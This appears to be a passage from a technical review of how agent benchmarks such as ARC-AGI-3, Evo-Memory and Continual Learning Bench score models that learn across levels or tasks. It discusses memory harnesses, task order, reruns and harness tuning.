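OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and "compaction" summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI changed both settings together, so these scores don't show how much each contributed.

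ARC Prize's testing policy now includes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward any notes it chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's provider, such as preserving the model's reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations.

Both harnesses provide memory, as the hidden state does in RL². The Standard harness keeps only the text that the model explicitly saved, while the Adapter can also keep reasoning that the model did not explicitly save. Either harness lets an agent learn from one level to the next. Kirk and colleagues' rule for zero-shot tests allows this only if the whole game counts as one episode.

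### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the semi-private games in both harnesses. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Cost of Standard run | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost of Adapter run | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
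| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 | 59.8 |

People usually quote the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but that compares maximum effort with high effort. At equal effort, the Adapter's advantage ranges from 36 to 60 points. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the differences among the four Adapter scores may be noise, but the gap between the harnesses is much too large and consistent to be noise.

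More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its earlier thoughts has to work out the game again at each move, and thinking harder makes up for some of the loss. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. That run should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of Astra's success must have come from something else, perhaps a fuller record of the game or plans the model wrote in its visible replies. Running Astra with only one of the two settings on would help settle this.

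The better memory also saved money. On games solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, according to TNW. All eight runs in the table still cost more than $10,000, the per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. A model held to that limit would have a smaller budget than Astra, so its score would not be directly comparable.

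ARC Prize also found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. If a harness discards any of this, Astra loses what it has learned about the game.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher score in its opening summary, with the claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW made this comparison too, but later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra led Sol by 54.9 points in the Standard harness. The other 37.2 points of the 92.1-point gap come from moving Astra to the Adapter and choosing its best reasoning effort there. Astra's lead might be smaller than 92.1 points if both models used the Adapter, because Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when OpenAI gave it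 similar memory.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. Faisal adds that it used a provider adapter. A game's score cannot exceed 100%, so tests with the adapter can no longer show which of the best models learns faster.

### Should the harness keep a model's reasoning?

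OpenAI argues that its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that its products preserve it. A harness that discards this reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions few customers will encounter. The human baseline supports this argument, because the people who set it could remember why they had made their last move. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and its test used only public games, but ARC Prize's Astra runs show a similar effect on non-public games.

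ARC Prize wants a test that treats every model alike. If each provider supplies its own memory system, differences in scores could come from the models or the memory systems. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted part of OpenAI's case in comments quoted by The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He would allow general-purpose settings that are available to any customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. The testing policy similarly requires separate, labelled results for the two harnesses, which it describes as answering "different evaluation questions".

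Results from the two harnesses should be reported separately because neither harness is neutral. A model that plans in private reasoning will lose more in the Standard harness than one that writes its plans into its replies, even if they learn equally well when nothing is discarded. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model takes notes in its replies. That is useful to developers whose software stores only a model's visible text, but those who will use the provider's own memory features need the Adapter score.

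The Adapter doesn't give a model practice on the games before scoring, and every exploratory move still counts, so Astra's 99.9% isn't inflated the way a score after unreported practice would be. But it is unfair to compare one model's Adapter score with another's Standard score as if only the models differed.

The Decoder's headline comparison of Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has this problem too, and it also mixes two sets of games. Sol's score comes from the public games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Opus 5's score as verified, which means that it comes from the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the choice of games may have favoured it in The Decoder's comparison. The official comparison, 7.8% against 30.2%, is also disputed. According to The Decoder, the argument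 was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface without features that Claude's interface already offered.

The difference between the public and semi-private games is also hard to correct for. The technical report describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, but the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set and says to expect higher scores on the semi-private set. Researchers who want to compare two models should use the same set for both.

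### Harnesses built for known games

ARC Prize objects more strongly to harnesses designed with ARC-AGI-3 in mind, and it distinguishes two ways they can mislead. The designers may know the games they will report scores on, as with the program that replays human moves. Or they may not know those games but still build in strategies that suit the benchmark in general, or train a model on thousands of imitations of the games. Either way, the score reflects human work on ARC-AGI-3 as well as the model's ability to handle something new. The objection would apply equally to a harness that an AI system had tuned on the public games.

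An early experiment shaped this policy. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let a model run Python code to search and reorganise the record of its past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

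ARC Prize concluded that models could read the pictures and use the controls well enough, since the same model nearly mastered TR87 once it had the right harness. It also concluded that success with an engineered harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

The first conclusion is convincing for TR87, but the same example counts against the second. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% shows that a harness can work on an unfamiliar game. Together, the two results show that transfer occurred but was very uneven. Scores with and without the harness for all 22 games the researchers had not seen would show much more clearly how often it helped.

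Later evidence suggests that this kind of harness can also help on private games. ARC Prize awarded its first mid-competition prize of 2026 to "The Duck", an entry by the research group Tufa Labs. The entry uses a small open-source language model that writes and runs Python to examine each game, much as in the Duke harness. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses the private games, with a score of 72.56%. That score is good evidence that a purpose-built system can learn new games in the ARC-AGI-3 format, but we can infer little from it about how the same system would handle a different kind of problem, which is what ARC Prize most wants to know.

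When ARC Prize verifies outside entries, it accepts a new ARC-AGI-3 score only if the results on the public and semi-private sets differ by no more than 15 points. This rule catches harnesses that fit only the public games, such as a replay program that scores 100% on them. A harness with good general strategies for the benchmark could still pass, so the rule doesn't catch overfitting to the benchmark as a whole.

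TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Clearing every level doesn't guarantee a high score, because an agent that used twice the baseline number of actions on each level would score only 25%.

### Playing again and keeping the better score

A developer can also raise an agent's score without improving the agent, by rerunning the games it did badly on and keeping the better result. If an agent has a 50% chance of a perfect score on each attempt at a game and otherwise scores zero, rerunning each failed game once raises its expected score from 50% to 75%.

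Rerunning only the games that went badly is selection on the test, because the developer uses the scores to decide which attempts count. An agent in normal use gets no such help. OpenAI points out that models playing ARC-AGI-3 can't see their scores and don't know how ARC Prize calculates them. Selective rerunning is also worse than rerunning every game and averaging, because it discards unlucky attempts but keeps lucky ones. If the harness saves anything from the failed attempt, the second attempt is no longer a first encounter with the game.

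Choosing among settings after seeing the results has the same effect, but milder. TNW reports that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the Adapter run at maximum effort. The published figure, 99.9%, matches the run at high effort. The difference is only 1.3 points, and ARC Prize's table shows all the runs, so readers can see how much the choice changed the score. Without such a table, they could not tell whether a setting works better or the run was lucky.

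Runs by Agno, a vendor of agent software, suggest how much luck affects scores. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% in a "cold" run and 100%, 94.81% and 100% in three "warm" runs, which could draw on earlier play. The warm runs averaged 98.3%, about two points above the cold run, but differed from one another by up to five points. Reporting only the best warm run would make the benefit of earlier play look almost twice as large as the average suggests.

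The scores are so close to the maximum that they leave little room to show improvement, so the number of actions is more informative here. Sol used 9,422 actions in the cold run and between 7,189 and 7,891 in the warm runs, 16 to 24% fewer, while completing about the same number of levels. This suggests that earlier play made Sol more efficient, though a single cold run isn't conclusive. A warm score also measures something different from the official score, which ARC Prize defines as performance on first contact with a game.

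### StochasticGoose: learning in the weights

Tufa Labs' StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview competition, used a small neural network instead of a language model. The network had four convolutional layers, the standard kind for images, and used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. StochasticGoose then favoured those actions. A network like this keeps no notes or transcript, so it can learn what the controls do in a hidden game only by adjusting its weights during play.

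StochasticGoose scored 12.58% on three hidden games and completed 18 levels. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, scored 6.71% by building a map of the game states it had visited and the moves that connected them. ARC Prize describes both as informed search, which explores as many actions as possible to try to find a winning combination.

The scoring rule heavily penalises agents that learn from scratch, because they need many examples and each example takes a move. An agent that uses ten times as many moves as the human baseline earns 1% of the credit for a level. On the current leaderboard for commercial models, it would not earn even that, because ARC Prize ends a run once the agent has used five times the human median number of moves on a level. A language model needs far fewer moves to learn the same facts, because it already has general knowledge from earlier training and can reason at length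 about a few moves without losing score.

StochasticGoose played different games from GPT-6 Astra and used far less computation, so their scores don't show that learning in the context is better than learning in the weights. A benchmark rule requiring fixed weights would exclude StochasticGoose and admit Astra in the Provider Adapter, although both learn from the game while ARC Prize is scoring them. For ARC-AGI-3, a description of the agent has to state what it carries between moves, between levels and between games, wherever the agent stores it.

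## Language-model agents that learn across the tasks of a benchmark

Better memory helped GPT-6 Astra across the levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game. Many newer agents also keep what they learn from one task to the next. A coding agent that has fixed one bug in a software library may remember where the relevant files are when it starts on another. Most benchmarks consist of separate tasks, and an agent normally starts each one afresh. If the agent keeps its experience, the tasks become a stream, and its score on each task depends on the ones before it.

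### How a stream changes the score

Task order doesn't affect a frozen agent's score, because its chance of solving the twentieth task doesn't depend on the first nineteen. For a learning agent, evaluators have to choose the order, what feedback follows each task, and whether the agent may retry a task. Any of these choices can change the score, even with the same agent and tasks.

In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) turned ten existing datasets into streams of tasks. After each task, the agent learns whether it succeeded and can store the attempt in its memory. The researchers ran two sets of text-based tasks, household chores and science experiments, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. They tested two simple agents: ExpRecent, which reuses recent attempts, and ExpRAG, which looks up the stored attempts most similar to the current task. Both succeeded 57% of the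 time in the easy-to-hard order, but in the hard-to-easy order ExpRAG succeeded 69% of the time and ExpRecent 60%, so the comparison between them depended on task order. Wei and colleagues suggest that successes on harder tasks are more useful later.

Feedback affects what the agent can safely reuse. When Wei and colleagues let failed attempts into the memory along with successful ones, ExpRAG's success rate on the household chores fell from 59% to 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it hardly changed on the chores but fell from 46% to 27% on the science experiments. An agent can keep failures out of its memory only if it finds out which attempts failed, so this feedback is part of its adaptation budget. An office assistant, for example, may finish many jobs without getting this feedback.

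Retries can hide the effect of learning from earlier tasks. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports success on the first attempt and within four attempts. On a benchmark of long conversations, GPT-5.2 without memory succeeded on the first attempt 52.8% of the time, while the paper's agent, which learns from earlier tasks, succeeded 67.4% of the time. Within four attempts, the model without memory reached 70.1% and the paper's agent 97.1%. But Reflexion, which takes notes on failed attempts at a task and carries nothing over to the next task, reached 98.2%, so learning from earlier tasks gave no advantage over Reflexion when both could retry.

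### Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

Test-then-learn scoring lets an agent learn from retries but keeps them out of its score. Mirtaheri and colleagues used it to compare ways of learning with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. They took 109 tasks from four existing benchmarks and grouped them by environment, so that experience of one task might help with another:

- 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library
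- 21 file-management jobs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps
- 22 measurements in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database, from a benchmark called BIRD-Critic

Each environment forms its own stream. For every task in it:

1. The agent makes 16 attempts with the same memory and weights.
2. The evaluators record the share of these attempts that succeed, p_j for task j.
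3. The agent receives the outcomes, with feedback such as the first requirement it failed, and updates its memory, its weights or both.
4. The agent makes 16 more attempts at the same task, which don't count towards the score, and learns from those too.
5. The agent moves to the next task with everything it has learned.

The score for a stream of N tasks is (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N)/N. Each p_j is a zero-shot score on task j, measured after the agent has practised on every earlier task in the same environment. If the second round counted too, the score would also reward the agent for using feedback on that same task.

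The table compares the stateless baseline with agents that keep records of earlier attempts in their context, update an adapter with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or do both. GRPO makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts whose reward was above the average for their round.

| Success rate (%) | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | BIRD-Critic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
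| Stateless baseline | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weight updates | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Retained context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Retained context added 20.6 points on average, but only 4.2 on the database queries. That average weights each environment equally, although the database queries make up 40% of the tasks. Averaging over all 109 tasks would give 28.5% for the baseline, 45.7% with retained context and 48.3% with both.

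Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four rules for managing the context, and the table uses the one with the highest average. That rule stores at most one successful attempt per task and stops adding new ones when the space is full. Choosing the best rule after seeing the results tends to overstate its benefit, but this can't explain a gain of 20 points, since even the worst rule averaged 43.5%.

The evidence for adding weight updates to retained context is weaker. The average gain with the best rule is 2.2 points, and more than half of it comes from one of the five task orders. Still, weight updates raised the average under all four rules, by between 1.1 and 6.3 points. They also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two further environments, each tested in a single order. The update method also matters. SDPO trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has also seen a successful attempt or feedback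 on a failed one. Without retained context, it left the average at 27.1%, slightly below the baseline.

By the time one of these agents reaches the tenth task, it has made 288 graded attempts at the first nine, while an assistant that does each job once would have made nine. The stateless baseline makes as many attempts as the agent but can't use them, so the difference between the two scores measures the value of this much practice and doesn't show what an agent would gain from doing each job once.

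The AppWorld tasks are also very similar to one another. They come from seven templates with three variants each, so whatever the order, the agent has already practised a variant of the same job before it attempts any of the last two variants from each template, which make up two thirds of the tasks. This is realistic for an assistant that often gets similar requests, but the 78.2% doesn't measure the agent's success rate on kinds of file-management jobs it has never seen.

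### How much the order matters

Mirtaheri and colleagues ran the tasks in each environment in five random orders. In ScienceWorld, the stateless baseline scored between 13.4% and 17.6%. An agent that stored successful attempts and dropped the oldest when its memory was full scored between 24.4% and 57.1%. Each run also sampled the model's responses independently, so the spread reflects sampling luck as well as task order. Early luck has lasting effects on a learning agent, because one successful attempt can become an example for every later task.

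Task order can be especially important under some rules for managing the context. On the 22 xarray bugs, one rule stored the best attempt from every round until the space was full, which happened at about the fourth task. The agent therefore faced the last bug with records of about three of the 21 earlier ones, and most of what it could remember depended on which tasks came first.

Testing only one task order could have changed the study's conclusion. In the first of the five orders, the best agent that only retained context averaged 51.9% over the four environments, and the best agent that also updated its weights with GRPO averaged 51.3%. The researchers reduced this problem by giving every method the same five orders and comparing methods within each one. Storing only successful attempts beat the stateless baseline in all 20 combinations of environment and order, which is stronger evidence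 than the averages alone.

### Fewer searches and fewer checks

The agents' records suggest that retained context helped because the agents remembered how their environment worked. With it, they looked up less code in xarray, almost stopped consulting the documentation in AppWorld, and surveyed the ScienceWorld rooms less often. They also finished more of their attempts within the turn limit.

But the agents also skipped checks that a new task still required. On the database tasks, agents with retained context increasingly submitted a corrected query without first running any query on the database. One AppWorld task required the agent to split a $119 electricity bill four ways. In one attempt with retained context, it read the bill correctly but requested $31.25 from each of three roommates instead of $29.75, and submitted without checking. The wrong amount could have come from an earlier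 variant of the task with a different bill, but the published excerpt doesn't show its source.

Adding GRPO brought back many of these checks while keeping the searches short. On the electricity bill task, the agent inspected the result before submitting in 7 of 16 attempts with both kinds of learning, compared with 1 of 16 with retained context alone. Successes rose from 10 to 16. Nine attempts succeeded without the inspection, so the extra checks can't account for all of the improvement. Mirtaheri and colleagues also caution that their observations don't establish what caused the gains.

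On the xarray and database tasks, agents with retained context submitted more correct answers and more wrong ones than the baseline, because they left fewer attempts unfinished. A success rate alone would not show the increase in wrong answers. Someone who has to find and undo every wrong answer might prefer the baseline.

### Measuring the gain from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* argues against building streams from the tasks of existing benchmarks, because those tasks test general skills and a strong model could do well on them without learning from earlier tasks. The benchmark's six sets of tasks contain facts that an agent can find out only by working through them. In one set, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, where electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns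 more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

Mirtaheri and colleagues built their streams from existing benchmarks, but they chose tasks that share an environment and subtracted the stateless baseline's score. This answers part of the objection, since a strong model that learned nothing would show no gain. Wei and colleagues found that their most elaborate memory method gained more on datasets with similar tasks, so a small gain on a varied dataset may only mean there was little to reuse.

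*Continual Learning Bench* reports how much of the possible improvement an agent achieved. If R is its average reward with its memory, R_0 its average reward as a stateless baseline, and R_max the highest possible reward, the normalised gain is

(R − R_0)/(R_max − R_0).

An agent that rises from 20 to 40 out of 100 has a gain of 25%, and so does one that rises from 80 to 85. The benchmark therefore also reports a normalised reward, which uses the same formula but replaces R_0 with GPT-5.4's stateless score for every agent. The two measures can rank agents differently. With a notepad for memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned more from experience than GPT-5.4 (a gain of 18.2% against 7.8%) but did the tasks less well (a reward of 3.5% against 8.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro with its full history in context had a gain of 6.2% but still scored below GPT-5.4 without any memory.

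The paper concludes that keeping the full history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. This is fairly well supported for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 25.4% with its full history and 18.2% with the notepad. GPT-5.4 gained almost the same amount with the full history (20.1%) as with a memory system called Mem0 (20.2%), with wide margins of error. It did worse with two other memory systems, so the result depends on which memory system is compared with the full history.

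The benchmark also separates gains on the first task after the environment changes from gains on later ones. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on that first task. Its experience helped while conditions stayed the same, but it had to learn again when they changed. An average over the whole stream would depend on how often the designers change the environment.

### Repeated games and repeated tasks

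In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the agent plays the same game several times instead of moving through different tasks. The 20 text games have strange hidden rules, so knowledge from pretraining is of little use. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The agent plays most games five times and the five hardest ten times. It can keep its memory throughout this series, which the evaluators run three times in all, erasing everything before each repeat. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between plays while the main rule stays the same.

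The benchmark reports the average score, the best score, and the "learning gain", which is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 61.0, with a learning gain of 23.0. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but had the largest learning gain, 25.2. An agent without memory can't learn between episodes, so its learning gain gives some idea of how noisy the measure is. That gain was −5.1 with Claude Opus 5 and +0.3 with Kimi K3 on the same games, so the −5.1 is more likely due to bad luck than to later episodes being harder. Qwen's 2.2-point lead over Opus 5.5 in learning gain is therefore too small to show that it learns more.

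An agent's best score can rise through repetition as well as learning. Claude Opus 5 without memory averaged 36.6, but its best scores averaged 53.4. The 17-point difference comes from picking the highest of five or ten episodes. The human scores have a similar problem, because Li and colleagues selected the top players by their best scores and then compared those scores with the agents'.

In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) run their agent, StepLearn, through a stream of tasks five times, and its main score is the average over all five rounds. During a task, StepLearn writes down possible lessons and can use them at its next step. It erases these notes when the task ends, but keeps hidden copies and tests them on later tasks. A lesson becomes available across tasks only after at least two other episodes have supported it.

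On household tasks with GPT-5-mini, StepLearn averaged 84.0% over the five rounds, compared with 71.3% for EvoTest, the next-best method. StepLearn already had its whole advantage in the first round, before it repeated any tasks, scoring 85.1% against EvoTest's 68.7%. That advantage could come from lessons learned within the first round or from the agent's prompts and scratchpad. When the researchers removed parts of the learning system one at a time, the score never fell below 76.4%. Testing a stateless version with the same prompts and scratchpad would show how much all the learning contributed.

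Running tasks in parallel also affects what an agent can learn. In StepLearn's web-browsing tests with GPT-5-mini, tasks ran in groups of 24, and lessons passed between tasks only after the whole group had finished, so the first 24 tasks couldn't benefit from one another. Running the same tasks one at a time might give a different score.

Some agents learn during a task but carry nothing over to the next. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) updates a model's weights every few steps and restores them at the end of the episode. On the same kind of household tasks, this raised the success rate of a Qwen model from 50.7% to 55.7%. The order of the tasks can't affect this result. Within a task, though, the model trains partly on text it has just written, so an agent that gets stuck may reinforce its own mistakes. The researchers reduce this risk by giving less weight to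 repeated phrases.

The main protocols differ as follows.

| Protocol | When memory is erased | Feedback | Frozen test on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | before each new stream | success, reward and details of failures | only in other environments |
| *Continual Learning Bench* | before each new run | reward after each task | no |
| *Evo-Memory* | not within a stream | whether the agent succeeded | no |
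| *Learn2Play Bench* | after 5 or 10 episodes of a game | results of each action and a final score | no |
| StepLearn | working notes after each episode, tested lessons kept | visible changes, errors and any reward | no |

### Freezing an agent after it has learned

A test-then-learn score includes the early tasks, which the agent attempted before it had learned much. To measure what the agent can do at the end, evaluators need to freeze it and test it on new tasks, as Chen and colleagues did. Such a test matters most for a protocol like StepLearn's, where four of the five rounds repeat earlier tasks.

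Mirtaheri and colleagues froze some of their final agents and tested them in the other three environments. Memories from each of the other environments improved performance on the xarray bugs but reduced it in AppWorld. This held under both context rules tested, though with only one trained agent for each rule and environment. Testing only the original model in AppWorld would not have shown that experience elsewhere could make it worse there. An agent that keeps learning after release therefore needs new tests as its memory or weights change.

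The researchers also removed either the memory or the weight updates from these agents and retested them on tasks they had already practised. Under one context rule, the full agent solved 43.8% of the xarray bugs, compared with 32.1% when it kept only the weight updates and 23.6% when it kept only the memory. Returning this agent to its original state would therefore have required both restoring the original weights and deleting the memory.

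### Tuning a harness on the benchmark's own tests

An agent can also learn by rewriting its harness. In harness evolution, a language model repeatedly runs an agent on many tasks, studies its attempts and revises the agent's prompts, tools and code. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object that earlier studies didn't compare this method with making more attempts on the same budget, and that they used a benchmark's own tests to improve the harness before reporting scores on the same tasks.

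The researchers compared several methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using three language models and a budget of five attempts or rounds. In parallel sampling, the agent makes five separate attempts. In sequential refinement, each attempt builds on the last. Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task, whereas harness evolution searches for one harness that suits all 89 tasks.

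If the model has access to the tests, it can see which of its five attempts succeeded, so a task counts as solved if any of them passes. Otherwise, the model has to choose its own final answer or rely on the last revision.

| Average success rate (%) | Without tests | With tests, any of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
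| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did no better than a single attempt with the original harness. The 0.8-point difference is well within the noise, since GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt score changed from 59.4% to 56.9% when the researchers repeated the test for the other comparison. Parallel sampling did better than a single attempt for all three models, which makes its 4-point advantage more convincing.

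When tests are available, the paper also compares 82.0% for parallel sampling with 69.7% for a single attempt using the evolved harness. This exaggerates the difference, because the tests picked out any successful attempt among the five parallel samples. A fairer comparison is with the 79.0% for harness evolution, and most of that gap comes from the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini. Parallel sampling led by 1.6 points with Claude Opus 4.6, and harness evolution led by 2.2 with GPT-5.4. Since the two methods were about equal with the larger models, the results give no reason to credit the evolved harness with more than the benefit of extra attempts.

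The researchers then split the tasks to see whether an evolved harness helps with new ones. They used 45 tasks to revise the harness, 10 to choose the best version, and 34 to test it. The average on the test tasks was 63.2% before and after the revisions. With so few tasks, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. On tasks that the search had already used, the evolved harness had raised single-attempt success by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to transfer.

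Wang and colleagues found larger benefits in long games, where agents get detailed feedback and still have much to learn. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 when they made repeated attempts with a fixed harness. Harness scaling raised these scores to 77.5 and 38.2 with the same number of actions. Memory alone accounted for part of the gain, raising the scores to 59.3 and 25.9. On five other games, with 12 hours per game, the average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

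Those gains support changing the harness while an agent works on a long, unfamiliar problem. Each game had its own harness, revised during the play that produced the score, so the gains don't contradict the result on held-out tasks. Testing whether such a harness is reusable would require freezing it after one set of games and scoring it on others.
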